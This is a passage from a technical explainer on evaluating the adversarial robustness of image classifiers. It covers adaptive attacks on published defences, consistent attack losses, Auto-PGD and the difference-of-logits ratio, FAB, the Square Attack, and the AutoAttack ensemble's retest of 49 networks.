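If an attack fails against a defence that uses randomness, the evaluator can fix the randomness to one value and attack again. If the attack still fails, it probably has a bug, because the supposed source of protection is gone. The checklist also recommends at least one attack that uses no gradients, though such attacks can also fail against randomised models.

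Evaluations should combine the results of different attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool a network on a different half of the images, reporting either attack alone gives 50% robust accuracy when the true figure is zero. Running several similar versions of PGD adds little, since they tend to fail on the same images.

Carlini and colleagues warned that their list was neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some useless defences would probably pass every check. Researchers can also easily fill it in as a formality. An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the list item by item, but its entire entry for adaptive attacks is one line naming three attacks, two of them standard.

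### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry then re-tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences. Using existing techniques, they found all thirteen less robust than reported.

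Sometimes ordinary PGD was enough. One defence trained several networks together and encouraged them to disagree about the wrong classes. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, with ten PGD steps of a tenth of the budget each. Tramèr and his co-authors strengthened the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
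| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three tries per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack on the survivors | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated | 0% |

Unlike PGD, Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. This is presumably why it found errors that PGD had missed.

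Another defence, k-winners-take-all, masked gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units at once. The loss stays flat and then jumps, which makes the gradient at any one point nearly useless. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy with adversarial training, based partly on transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest black-box test. Tramèr and his co-authors instead estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, much as EOT does, although the network isn't random. After 100 steps of their attack, accuracy was 0.16%.

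A third defence had networks vote using error-correcting codes. Its designers reported almost 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5 and cited the accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. That result was a warning sign, because a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same plain grey, which limits any ten-class model to about 10% accuracy. An unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials had inflated the accuracy. Removing this chain and using the margin loss reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five starts per class, reduced it to below 5%.

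### Consistent losses

An attack can fail even with perfect gradients because its loss measures the wrong thing. Tramèr and his co-authors call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even an optimiser that finds the highest value may return an image the model classifies correctly, so more steps and restarts don't solve the problem.

One defence used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class and predicted the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its designers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class scores 5 and its closest rival scores 3. One change to the image raises these scores to 9 and 8, and another changes them to 2 and 4. The attack's objective is higher for the first change, because 8 is more than 4, but only the second change causes an error.

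A consistent alternative is the score of a chosen wrong class minus the highest score of any other class. This difference is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. When Tramèr and his co-authors maximised it for each wrong class in turn, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images. They had expected this defence to withstand their attacks because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

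Cross-entropy isn't fully consistent with whether the prediction is correct either when there are more than two classes. If the true class has a probability of 0.40 and two others have 0.30 each, the prediction is correct and the loss is 0.92. If the true class has 0.45 and another class has 0.55, the prediction is wrong but the loss is lower, at 0.80. The margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class has the correct sign in both cases.

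Detectors make evaluation harder because an attack must also avoid being flagged. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and his co-authors tested added noise to an image and rejected it if the logits shifted in an unusual way. Standard PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong class, which this test can detect. Expectation over transformation (EOT) gave a better gradient but didn't solve this, because the loss still rewarded high confidence. Tramèr and his co-authors instead minimised the difference between the image's logits and those of an ordinary image from another class, averaging this loss over the noise. The detector had reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks, but it caught none of these.

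An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. Against three networks that decide by majority vote, the team averaged the networks' probabilities, knowing that this loss was inconsistent, and reduced accuracy to 1.5%. Because a successful attack needs no further justification, consistency matters mainly when an attack fails.

### Good advice, unreliable results

The designers of these thirteen defences already had published advice and most of the tools that later broke the defences when they tested them. Most had tried to attack their own defences but still overestimated robustness, in several cases by about 50 percentage points. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand, because for any attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, then new, only partly broke two defences that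 the paper's own attacks broke completely.

An attack designed by hand depends on the skill and effort of its designer, who had usually also proposed the defence and had little reason to want the attack to succeed. Independent checks were scarce. Carlini and colleagues estimated that there was one re-evaluation paper for every ten that proposed defences. Re-evaluation was also slow, partly because many authors didn't release their code. For the ICLR 2018 study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

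## Auto-PGD and a loss that ignores scale, 2020

In 2020 Croce and Hein tried to make an attack's result depend as little as possible on who runs it. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its own step size during the run, and their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) replaces cross-entropy as the surrogate loss. Both use the same settings for every model.

### Three complaints about PGD

Croce and Hein first criticized PGD's fixed step size. A fixed step doesn't guarantee convergence, even on a convex problem such as the margin with a bend in it. The best step also differs from model to model, so Mosbach and colleagues could only advise evaluators to search exhaustively over PGD's settings for each model and to add many restarts.

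PGD also doesn't adjust its steps to the iteration budget. Raising the budget from 100 to 1,000 iterations only adds 900 steps of the same size. Croce and Hein found that the loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which didn't give better results either. A high iteration count is therefore poor evidence of a strong attack.

Their last complaint was that PGD uses the same step size whether the loss has just risen 20 times in a row or has stopped rising. Some evaluators already reduced the step size on a fixed schedule. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) suggests, as a starting point, cutting it tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. This schedule depends on the iteration budget rather than on progress, and the paper still leaves the user to tune the step size, loss and optimiser for each model.

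### APGD line by line

APGD begins with a step size η of 2ε. Under an L-infinity budget, 2ε is the full width of the allowed range, so the first step carries every value with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its range, wherever it started (or to the limit of valid pixel values, if that comes first). The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current point: z = P( x_now + η · sign(g) ).
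2. Mix this with the previous movement: x_next = P( x_now + 0.75·(z − x_now) + 0.25·(x_now − x_previous) ).
3. If x_next has the highest loss so far, store it as the best point.
4. At a checkpoint, decide whether to halve η. If η is halved, go back to the best point and continue from there.
5. When the iterations run out, return the best point.

The second line adds momentum by carrying over a quarter of the previous movement. Croce and Hein included it because the early steps are so large that each one would otherwise wipe out the effect of the one before.

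APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds at a checkpoint.

**Condition 1** is met if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. If there were 22 updates, at least 17 must have raised it for the step size to stay the same.

**Condition 2.** The step size was not halved at the last checkpoint, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles that the first one misses. A run could pass the 75% test without ever finding a better point if it kept raising the loss slightly four times and losing all the gains on the fifth update. The second condition doesn't apply straight after a halving, so a new step size stays in place for a full interval before the lack of a new best point alone can reduce it again.

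The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the iteration budget. The first comes at 22% of it. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6%:

p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, next p = p + max( last interval − 0.03, 0.06 )

With 100 iterations, this gives checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If APGD halves the step at every checkpoint, the step is 2ε until iteration 22, ε until iteration 41 and ε/2 until iteration 57, so the attack spends more than half of the run making large moves around the allowed set. The checkpoints then come closer together, and the step falls from ε/4 to ε/64 by iteration 93. The long early phase serves some of the same purpose as random restarts in ordinary PGD, and the shorter later intervals let the attack refine the best point so far.

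The bent margin, 4·|t − 0.07| − 0.05, shows why this helps. There ε is 0.10, the search starts at t = 0, and the prediction is wrong only between t = 0.0575 and t = 0.0825. Leaving out momentum to keep the arithmetic simple, a run of 100 iterations goes like this:

| Iterations | Step | Points visited after the start | Lowest margin so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 0.20 | 0.10 and −0.10 in turn | 0.07 |
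| 23–41 | 0.10 | 0 and 0.10 in turn | 0.07 |
| 42–57 | 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.10 in turn | 0.03 |
| 58 | 0.025 | 0.075 | −0.03 |

Only about half of the updates improve the loss in each of the first three rows, so Condition 1 halves the step size each time. After the third halving, the search returns to its best point, t = 0.05, and the next step reaches an adversarial example. With a budget of 25 iterations, the checkpoints would move to 6, 11, 15, 18, 20, 22, 24 and 25, and the attack would find the same error at iteration 16.

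Croce and Hein tested this adaptation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD or TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, and APGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. At every budget, APGD reached a higher loss than any of the fixed-step runs, which plateaued. With more iterations, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first, because the exploration phase was longer, but it ended higher.

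### Why cross-entropy fails on confident networks

A good step size is no help if the gradient is zero. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant never changes a prediction, but it can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss disappear. Write p for the probability of each class. The gradient with respect to the input is

(p_true − 1) · (gradient of the true logit) + sum over the other classes of p_i · (gradient of logit i)

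If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and every term contributes to the gradient. Multiplying the logits by 100 increases the true class's lead over the second class from 2 to 200, so the second class's probability falls to about 10^−87. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10^−45, so the computer stores the probabilities as 1, 0 and 0, and every term of the gradient is exactly zero.

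PGD under an L-infinity budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so a value of 10^−87 would cause no problem in exact arithmetic. The gradient is masked only because such a small value rounds to zero.

Rounding can distort the gradient even when it doesn't erase it completely. If we multiply the logits by 10, the second class has a probability of about 2 × 10^−9, which the computer can store. But the true class's probability rounds to 1, so the first term of the gradient vanishes. The remaining gradient directs the attack to raise the second class's score, but not to lower the true class's score. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify both rounding and complete underflow as reasons that attacks using cross-entropy overestimate robustness.

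Carlini and Wagner had found the same problem in defensive distillation. Dividing the distilled network's logits by the constant used in training restored the gradients, but the one-step attack still failed, so a non-zero gradient is necessary but not always enough.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019), in which Atzmon and colleagues trained networks to keep their decision boundaries at a set distance from the training images. Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy at ε = 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to lower the measured accuracy to a much more realistic level, although the rescaled networks made the same predictions as the original.

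Atzmon and colleagues had noticed the weakness themselves while revising their paper. Their network classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. Under PGD on cross-entropy its accuracy was 79.74%, which would have put it about 26 percentage points ahead of the best rival they tested. When the attack used a margin loss instead, accuracy fell to 43.17%, somewhat below the rivals'. They reported both figures and blamed the drop on large gradients at the decision boundary.

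APGD's step-size rule made no difference when Croce and Hein attacked this network with cross-entropy. APGD and six versions of PGD with different step sizes all left accuracy at 78.94%. With the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, APGD left it at about 40%.

The same failure still occurs. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), APGD with cross-entropy could not reduce one network's accuracy to zero even at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the entire image. Extensive tuning didn't help, so the evaluators changed the loss.

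### The difference-of-logits ratio

The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids the exponentials that cause this underflow, but it still changes with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein pointed out that a sufficiently extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their DLR loss divides the margin by another difference between logits, so that the scale cancels:

DLR = −(logit of y − highest logit of any other class) / (z₁ − z₃)

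Here z₁ is the highest logit of all and z₃ the third highest. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Rescaling changes the other quantities but not this one:

| Logits | Margin | Probability of second class | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.117 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 20 | about 2 × 10^−9 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 200 | about 10^−87, stored as 0 | −0.5 |

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive once another class has a higher logit than the true one. If the true class ranks third, the loss is 1 and its gradient is zero, but by then the attack has succeeded.

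Croce and Hein chose the denominator to favour points where the top two classes are close together and the third is well behind. As a side effect, lowering the third logit from 1 to −3 raises the loss from −0.5 to −0.25, as much as raising the second logit from 3 to 4 does, yet only the second change brings the prediction closer to an error. This may partly explain why the plain margin works better on some networks. On the network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, APGD left 44.5% accuracy with DLR and about 40% with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

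DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-highest logit. It has no direct substitute for two-class problems. With only two logits, a loss that ignores shifts and scale can depend only on which logit is higher, so it gives an attack no useful gradient. The election study used a "modified DLR loss" with no denominator, which is the Carlini-Wagner margin loss and works with two classes.

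The targeted form aims at one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(logit of y − logit of t) / ( z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2 )

The denominator has to change because the original one could cancel the numerator. With logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the third class as the target, the original denominator would give −4/4 = −1, and the loss would stay at −1 as long as the order of the classes didn't change. The new denominator gives −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and the loss can still vary with the logits. The targeted form needs at least four classes because its denominator uses the fourth-highest logit.

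An evaluator runs the targeted attack once for each of several wrong classes, normally the nine that score highest on the unaltered image. Croce and Hein compared this with five random restarts of the untargeted attack. The targeted attack reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The largest gap was on a CIFAR-10 network that kept 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. On MNIST, however, the untargeted attack was stronger for six of nine networks.

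### APGD against fixed steps on 43 models

Croce and Hein then compared APGD with PGD on 43 published models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. They ran six versions of PGD, using fixed step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack used 100 iterations and five restarts. The second column of the table shows the number of models on which APGD reduced accuracy more than all six versions of PGD. The third shows the average accuracy under PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which was most often the best of the six.

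| Loss | APGD beat all six | Average under PGD, ε/4 | Average under APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The average gain from the step-size rule is only one or two percentage points. But counting wins against the best of six PGD versions is a hard test, since an evaluator would have to run all six on each model to find the best. On six further models trained for L2 budgets, APGD beat every version of PGD on four models with cross-entropy, five with the Carlini-Wagner loss and four with DLR. The choice of loss hardly mattered on these models.

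Changing the loss had a larger effect for L-infinity. APGD lowered average accuracy by 5.5 points more with DLR than with cross-entropy. Eight models accounted for nearly all of this difference, and on the remaining 35 the two losses were about equally strong on average. One of the eight kept 85.58% accuracy under cross-entropy and less than 1% under DLR. DLR is therefore useful mainly for the few models whose robustness cross-entropy greatly overestimates. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, cross-entropy was the stronger loss by about 1.5 points.

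Croce and Hein compared the Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses using the strongest attack on each model. The Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger.

APGD did worse than fixed-step PGD mainly on models where the extreme step of 2ε was the best fixed choice. On most other models, steps of 2ε were clearly worse than smaller ones. The clearest case of APGD doing worse is a CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial interpolation. With cross-entropy, PGD with steps of 2ε reduced its accuracy to 62.52%, while APGD reduced it only to 69.36%. Both figures were far too high, because the targeted DLR attack cut the network's accuracy to 37.54%. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so badly that following the gradient carefully is useless, while very large steps act as a partly guided random search.

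Neither remedy is enough if the gradient carries little information. On a network with the k-winners-take-all defence, APGD left accuracy at 31% to 32% with each of the three losses. The attack that Tramèr and his co-authors designed for that defence reduced accuracy to almost zero.

### Later losses and what "parameter-free" means

Researchers have improved on DLR since 2020 but have mostly kept the step-size rule unchanged. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) changes the direction of each step but keeps APGD's first step, checkpoints and both conditions.

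Yu and colleagues repair cross-entropy by dividing all the logits by the gap between the top two before computing the loss. They treat that gap as a constant when they take the gradient. Logits of 5, 3, 1 and of 500, 300, 100 both become 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, so scale no longer matters, and the loss still uses every class. Their full method also recalculates the best scale at every step to keep rounding errors small. In 100 iterations of PGD with a shrinking step, it left lower accuracy than untargeted DLR on all 30 models they tested, usually by about one point. On the network from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, the repaired loss left accuracy at 40.12%, compared with 79.12% for ordinary cross-entropy. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) instead uses a margin between probabilities, and reports that the resulting attack beats all earlier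 single attacks.

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) combines the two original losses, using cross-entropy for the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop and DLR for everything after that. On one large CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under APGD was 70.28% with cross-entropy, 68.23% with DLR and 67.67% with the combination. Using the losses in the opposite order gave 69.55%. The targeted attack lowered accuracy slightly more than the combination did, to 67.29%, but took seven times as long.

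Cross-entropy also has an advantage over DLR, because maximising it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class even after the prediction has changed. This helps against randomised defences, where an image that is only just misclassified in one run may be classified correctly in the next.

Croce and Hein, who call APGD parameter-free, fixed its parameters in advance for every model, so the user does not tune them. These are the momentum of 0.75, the 75% threshold, the first step of 2ε and the spacing of the checkpoints. The user still chooses the number of iterations, as Croce and Hein state and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) repeats. Someone who runs APGD on its own also chooses the loss and the number of restarts.

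Auto-PGD is much weaker with the default settings in Torchattacks, a widely available library of attacks, than with the settings Croce and Hein used. They ran 100 iterations, while Torchattacks runs 10 by default, with cross-entropy and a single start. With so few iterations, the Torchattacks code first checks whether to halve the step size after the second update and then checks again after every update, which leaves almost no time for exploration.

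## The AutoAttack ensemble and its retest of published defences, 2020

A self-adjusting step size and a better loss help little when the gradient carries almost no information, as happened with the k-winners-take-all defence. Croce and Hein therefore combined two versions of Auto-PGD (APGD) with two existing attacks that search in other ways, and fixed every setting in advance. They called this ensemble AutoAttack and used it to retest 49 published networks. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than had been reported.

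### The four members

AutoAttack runs these attacks on each image:

1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss, once, for 100 iterations.
2. APGD on the targeted difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), for 100 iterations against each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, for 100 iterations against each of nine wrong classes.
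4. The Square Attack, which recolours random squares of the image and uses only the network's output scores, for 5,000 queries.

The targeted attacks aim at nine wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only the 9 highest-scoring of 999 on ImageNet. The ensemble originally used untargeted versions of FAB and the DLR attack. Targeted versions replaced them in August 2020 to make the evaluation faster, more accurate and practical with many classes, according to the notes to the released code, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020).

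### How FAB finds the boundary

APGD looks for any error within a fixed budget. FAB instead looks for the adversarial example closest to the original image, and only afterwards does the evaluator check whether it lies within the budget. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe the method. For a chosen wrong class, each iteration goes as follows:

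1. Compute how far the true class's logit is above the wrong class's, and the gradient of this difference. Treating the difference as linear gives a flat approximation of the boundary between the two classes.
2. Find the point on this flat boundary nearest to the current image, and the point on it nearest to the original image. Both must have valid pixel values.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, overshooting slightly to help cross the real boundary. The weight on the original image's point keeps the search from drifting away.
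4. If the network now misclassifies the image, store it if it is the closest adversarial example so far. Then go a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue.

At the end, FAB searches along the line between the original and the closest adversarial example for a point even nearer to the boundary.

On the bent margin from earlier, 4·|t − 0.07| − 0.05, FAB finds an error that PGD with steps of 0.05 missed. At t = 0 the margin is 0.23 and falls by 4 per unit of t, so the approximate boundary is at 0.23/4 = 0.0575. With a 5% overshoot, FAB moves to about 0.060, where the prediction is wrong. The final search then brings t back to the true boundary at 0.0575.

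FAB needs no step size, because it sets how far to move from the ratio of the logit difference to the size of its gradient. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both by ten, so the move stays the same. FAB therefore avoids two causes of failure in PGD, a badly chosen step size and a cross-entropy gradient that rounds to zero.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019). Pang and colleagues replaced the usual training loss with one that packs the network's internal representations of the images more densely, and reported better robustness even under strong adaptive attacks. The budget is 8/255.

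| Attack | Step size | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | ε/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| The same, with logits divided by a million | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| The same, with logits divided by a million | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB, with the original logits | none | 0.3% |

A single run of FAB also gives the robust accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each. If the closest adversarial example FAB finds for an image is 0.02 away, that image counts as broken at every budget from 0.02 upwards.

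The untargeted version of FAB computes a gradient for every class at each iteration, which is impractical with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The targeted version needs only one gradient per iteration. It was also stronger in 29 of 32 comparisons on CIFAR-10, although the untargeted version was stronger on eight of nine MNIST networks. Both versions depend on the gradient's direction, so they can fail when it is misleading.

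### Random squares instead of gradients

The Square Attack, from *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), is a black-box attack that needs only the network's scores. Under an L-infinity budget, it starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, it shifts each colour channel up or down by ε at random. It then repeats a simple trial:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
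2. For each colour channel, set the whole square to either ε above or ε below the original image, again at random.
3. Run the network on the result. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.

The attack stops as soon as the prediction is wrong. In AutoAttack, the squares initially cover 80% of the image, and their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 trials, so on a CIFAR-10 image their sides shrink from 29 pixels to 4. The attack explores with large squares and then refines the result with small ones, much as APGD does by shrinking its steps.

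The attack keeps every value at the edge of the budget, where successful L-infinity changes usually lie, except in pixels that are already nearly black or white. It uses squares because image networks typically apply small square filters across the picture, and these filters fit entirely inside a solid square in more positions than inside any other shape of the same area. On an ordinary ImageNet network, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 when they scattered the same number of changed pixels at random.

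The Square Attack ignores gradients, so it can find errors when the loss is flat or jagged around the image. Mosbach and colleagues had needed 10,000 restarts of PGD to cut the accuracy of two MNIST defences, logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, to 5.0% and 4.1%. One run of the Square Attack with 20,000 queries cut them to 2.6% and 6.1%. The difference was larger for an MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks but tested with an L2 budget of 2.0. PGD with 100 restarts cut its accuracy to 59.8%, while one run of the Square Attack cut it to 16.7%.

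Random search is inefficient when the gradient is informative, and 5,000 queries are often too few for it to match APGD on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

### What a run costs

A forward pass computes the network's scores, and a backward pass computes a gradient. Each APGD iteration needs one of each. FAB needs two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, plus three forward passes for the final search against each target class. For an image that survives everything, this adds up as follows:

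| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 100 | 100 |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 7,827 | 1,900 |

The standard version runs the attacks in sequence and drops each image once an attack breaks it, so robust networks take the longest to test. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, counted 47.20 million forward and 11.70 million backward passes for one CIFAR-10 network tested on 10,000 images. AutoAttack left the network with 60.04% accuracy. By the count above, the 6,004 surviving images alone need 47.0 million forward and 11.4 million backward passes, so nearly all the computation goes to images that AutoAttack never breaks. For a network left with 1.35% accuracy, the whole test took 3.10 million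 forward and 2.30 million backward passes.

Liu and colleagues reduced the computation needed with an attack that learns which starting directions work on a given network and gradually stops attacking the images that look hardest to fool. On average, it used about a tenth as many forward passes as AutoAttack and reduced accuracy by a further 0.1 percentage points.

Users sometimes run only part of the ensemble to save time. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports that a full test of 1,024 images took several hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. For faster tests during development, the paper used only the two APGD attacks, which caused most of the loss in accuracy.

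### Scoring by the worst case

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks finds an adversarial example. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. Attack A breaks 300 of those 900, attack B breaks 350, and 250 images are in both groups.

| Attacks used | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 300 | 60% |
| B alone | 350 | 55% |
| A and B | 300 + 350 − 250 = 400 | 50% |

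Reporting only the result of B, the better attack, would overstate robust accuracy by at least five points, because 50 of the images it missed have known adversarial examples.

An attack therefore adds to an ensemble only the images that it breaks and the other attacks miss. Attack A breaks 300 images by itself but adds only 50 to attack B's total. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses this principle in an algorithm that builds ensembles. At each stage, the algorithm adds the attack that gives the largest improvement per iteration.

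### The retest of 49 networks

Croce and Hein retested 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks and six trained for L2. The networks came from recent papers at leading conferences and covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Croce and Hein used the original networks where possible and otherwise retrained them with the authors' code. They attacked every test image except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000.

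Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one network. The difference was over 10 percentage points for 13 networks and over 30 points for eight of those. The median difference was 3.9 points. Some of the smallest differences may not be meaningful, because some published figures came from only a subset of the images. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network with a published accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. Its designers had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 gradient steps per image.

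AutoAttack's computational budget was similar to the average budget in the original evaluations, so extra computation doesn't explain the lower robust accuracies. Most of them are due to better use of the gradient. Targeted APGD alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the published one for 45 of the 49 networks, FAB for 39, APGD on cross-entropy for 21 and the Square Attack for 17.

The table gives the percentage of images still classified correctly for five networks. The budget is 8/255 for the first two, 0.031 for k-winners-take-all, 0.02 for the ensemble and 0.3 for MNIST.

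| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
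| Ensemble trained to disagree, CIFAR-10 | 93.44 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 88.55 | 0.00 | 30.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a percentage point, and the published accuracy was only three points above the 44.04% measured with AutoAttack. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, the two highest published accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.45% and 26.93% under AutoAttack, both well below the Mądry network's result. The networks that did best in the retest nearly all used some form of adversarial training, often with extra training data.

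The Square Attack was the strongest attack in the ensemble, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. On eight of them, it lowered accuracy 0.6 to 5.6 points further than targeted APGD did. Gradient-based attacks often need many restarts on such networks. Using the Square Attack with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues to 88.25%, close to the best white-box result at the time, 88.13%.

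A verifier had proved that at least 93.32% of the predictions of the most robust MNIST network in the retest were robust, and AutoAttack failed to break 93.96% of them. AutoAttack's figure for this network is therefore at most 0.64 points too high. The retest has no such check for the large CIFAR-10 networks.

The sample may also make published defences look better than they were. Several authors didn't reply to requests for their networks or couldn't provide them, so nobody else could run those defences to try to break them.

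### Where each member failed

For each attack, Croce and Hein compared a network's accuracy under that attack with its accuracy under the strongest single attack on the same network. They used the largest gap across networks as the measure of the attack's worst failure.

| Attack | Worst gap, in percentage points | Network |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 89 | Pang and colleagues |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | 12 | k-winners-take-all |
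| Targeted FAB | 59 | k-winners-take-all |
| Square Attack | 89 | Ensemble trained to disagree |

(For the Square Attack, Croce and Hein's text gives 70 points, but their additional results include the larger gap on the ensemble.)

FAB didn't break any images on the k-winners-take-all network, because the network's output jumps too often for a flat approximation of the decision boundary to be useful. Square Attack worked best there, since it makes large changes and needs no gradient. On the ensemble defence, the gradients were good enough for the other three attacks to break almost every image, while Square Attack's 5,000 random trials broke only about one in twenty.

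Combining the attacks usually broke few more images than the strongest single attack did. Across the 49 networks, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was usually less than 0.1 points lower than under its strongest member, and never more than 2.2 points lower. The main benefit of the ensemble is that an evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which attack will fail. On the network from Pang and colleagues, APGD on cross-entropy alone would have given a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while the other two gradient-based attacks reduced it to zero.

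These gaps can't reveal an error that all four attacks missed, because they are measured against the strongest attack in the ensemble, not the true robust accuracy.

### A version for randomised defences

For defences that add randomness, Croce and Hein adapted the ensemble in several ways:

- APGD averages 20 gradients at every step, which is expectation over transformation (EOT), and uses the untargeted cross-entropy and DLR losses.
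- The Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the average margin over 20 runs of the network. To save time, it makes 1,000 trials instead of 5,000.
- FAB is left out, since it returns images almost exactly on the boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct prediction.

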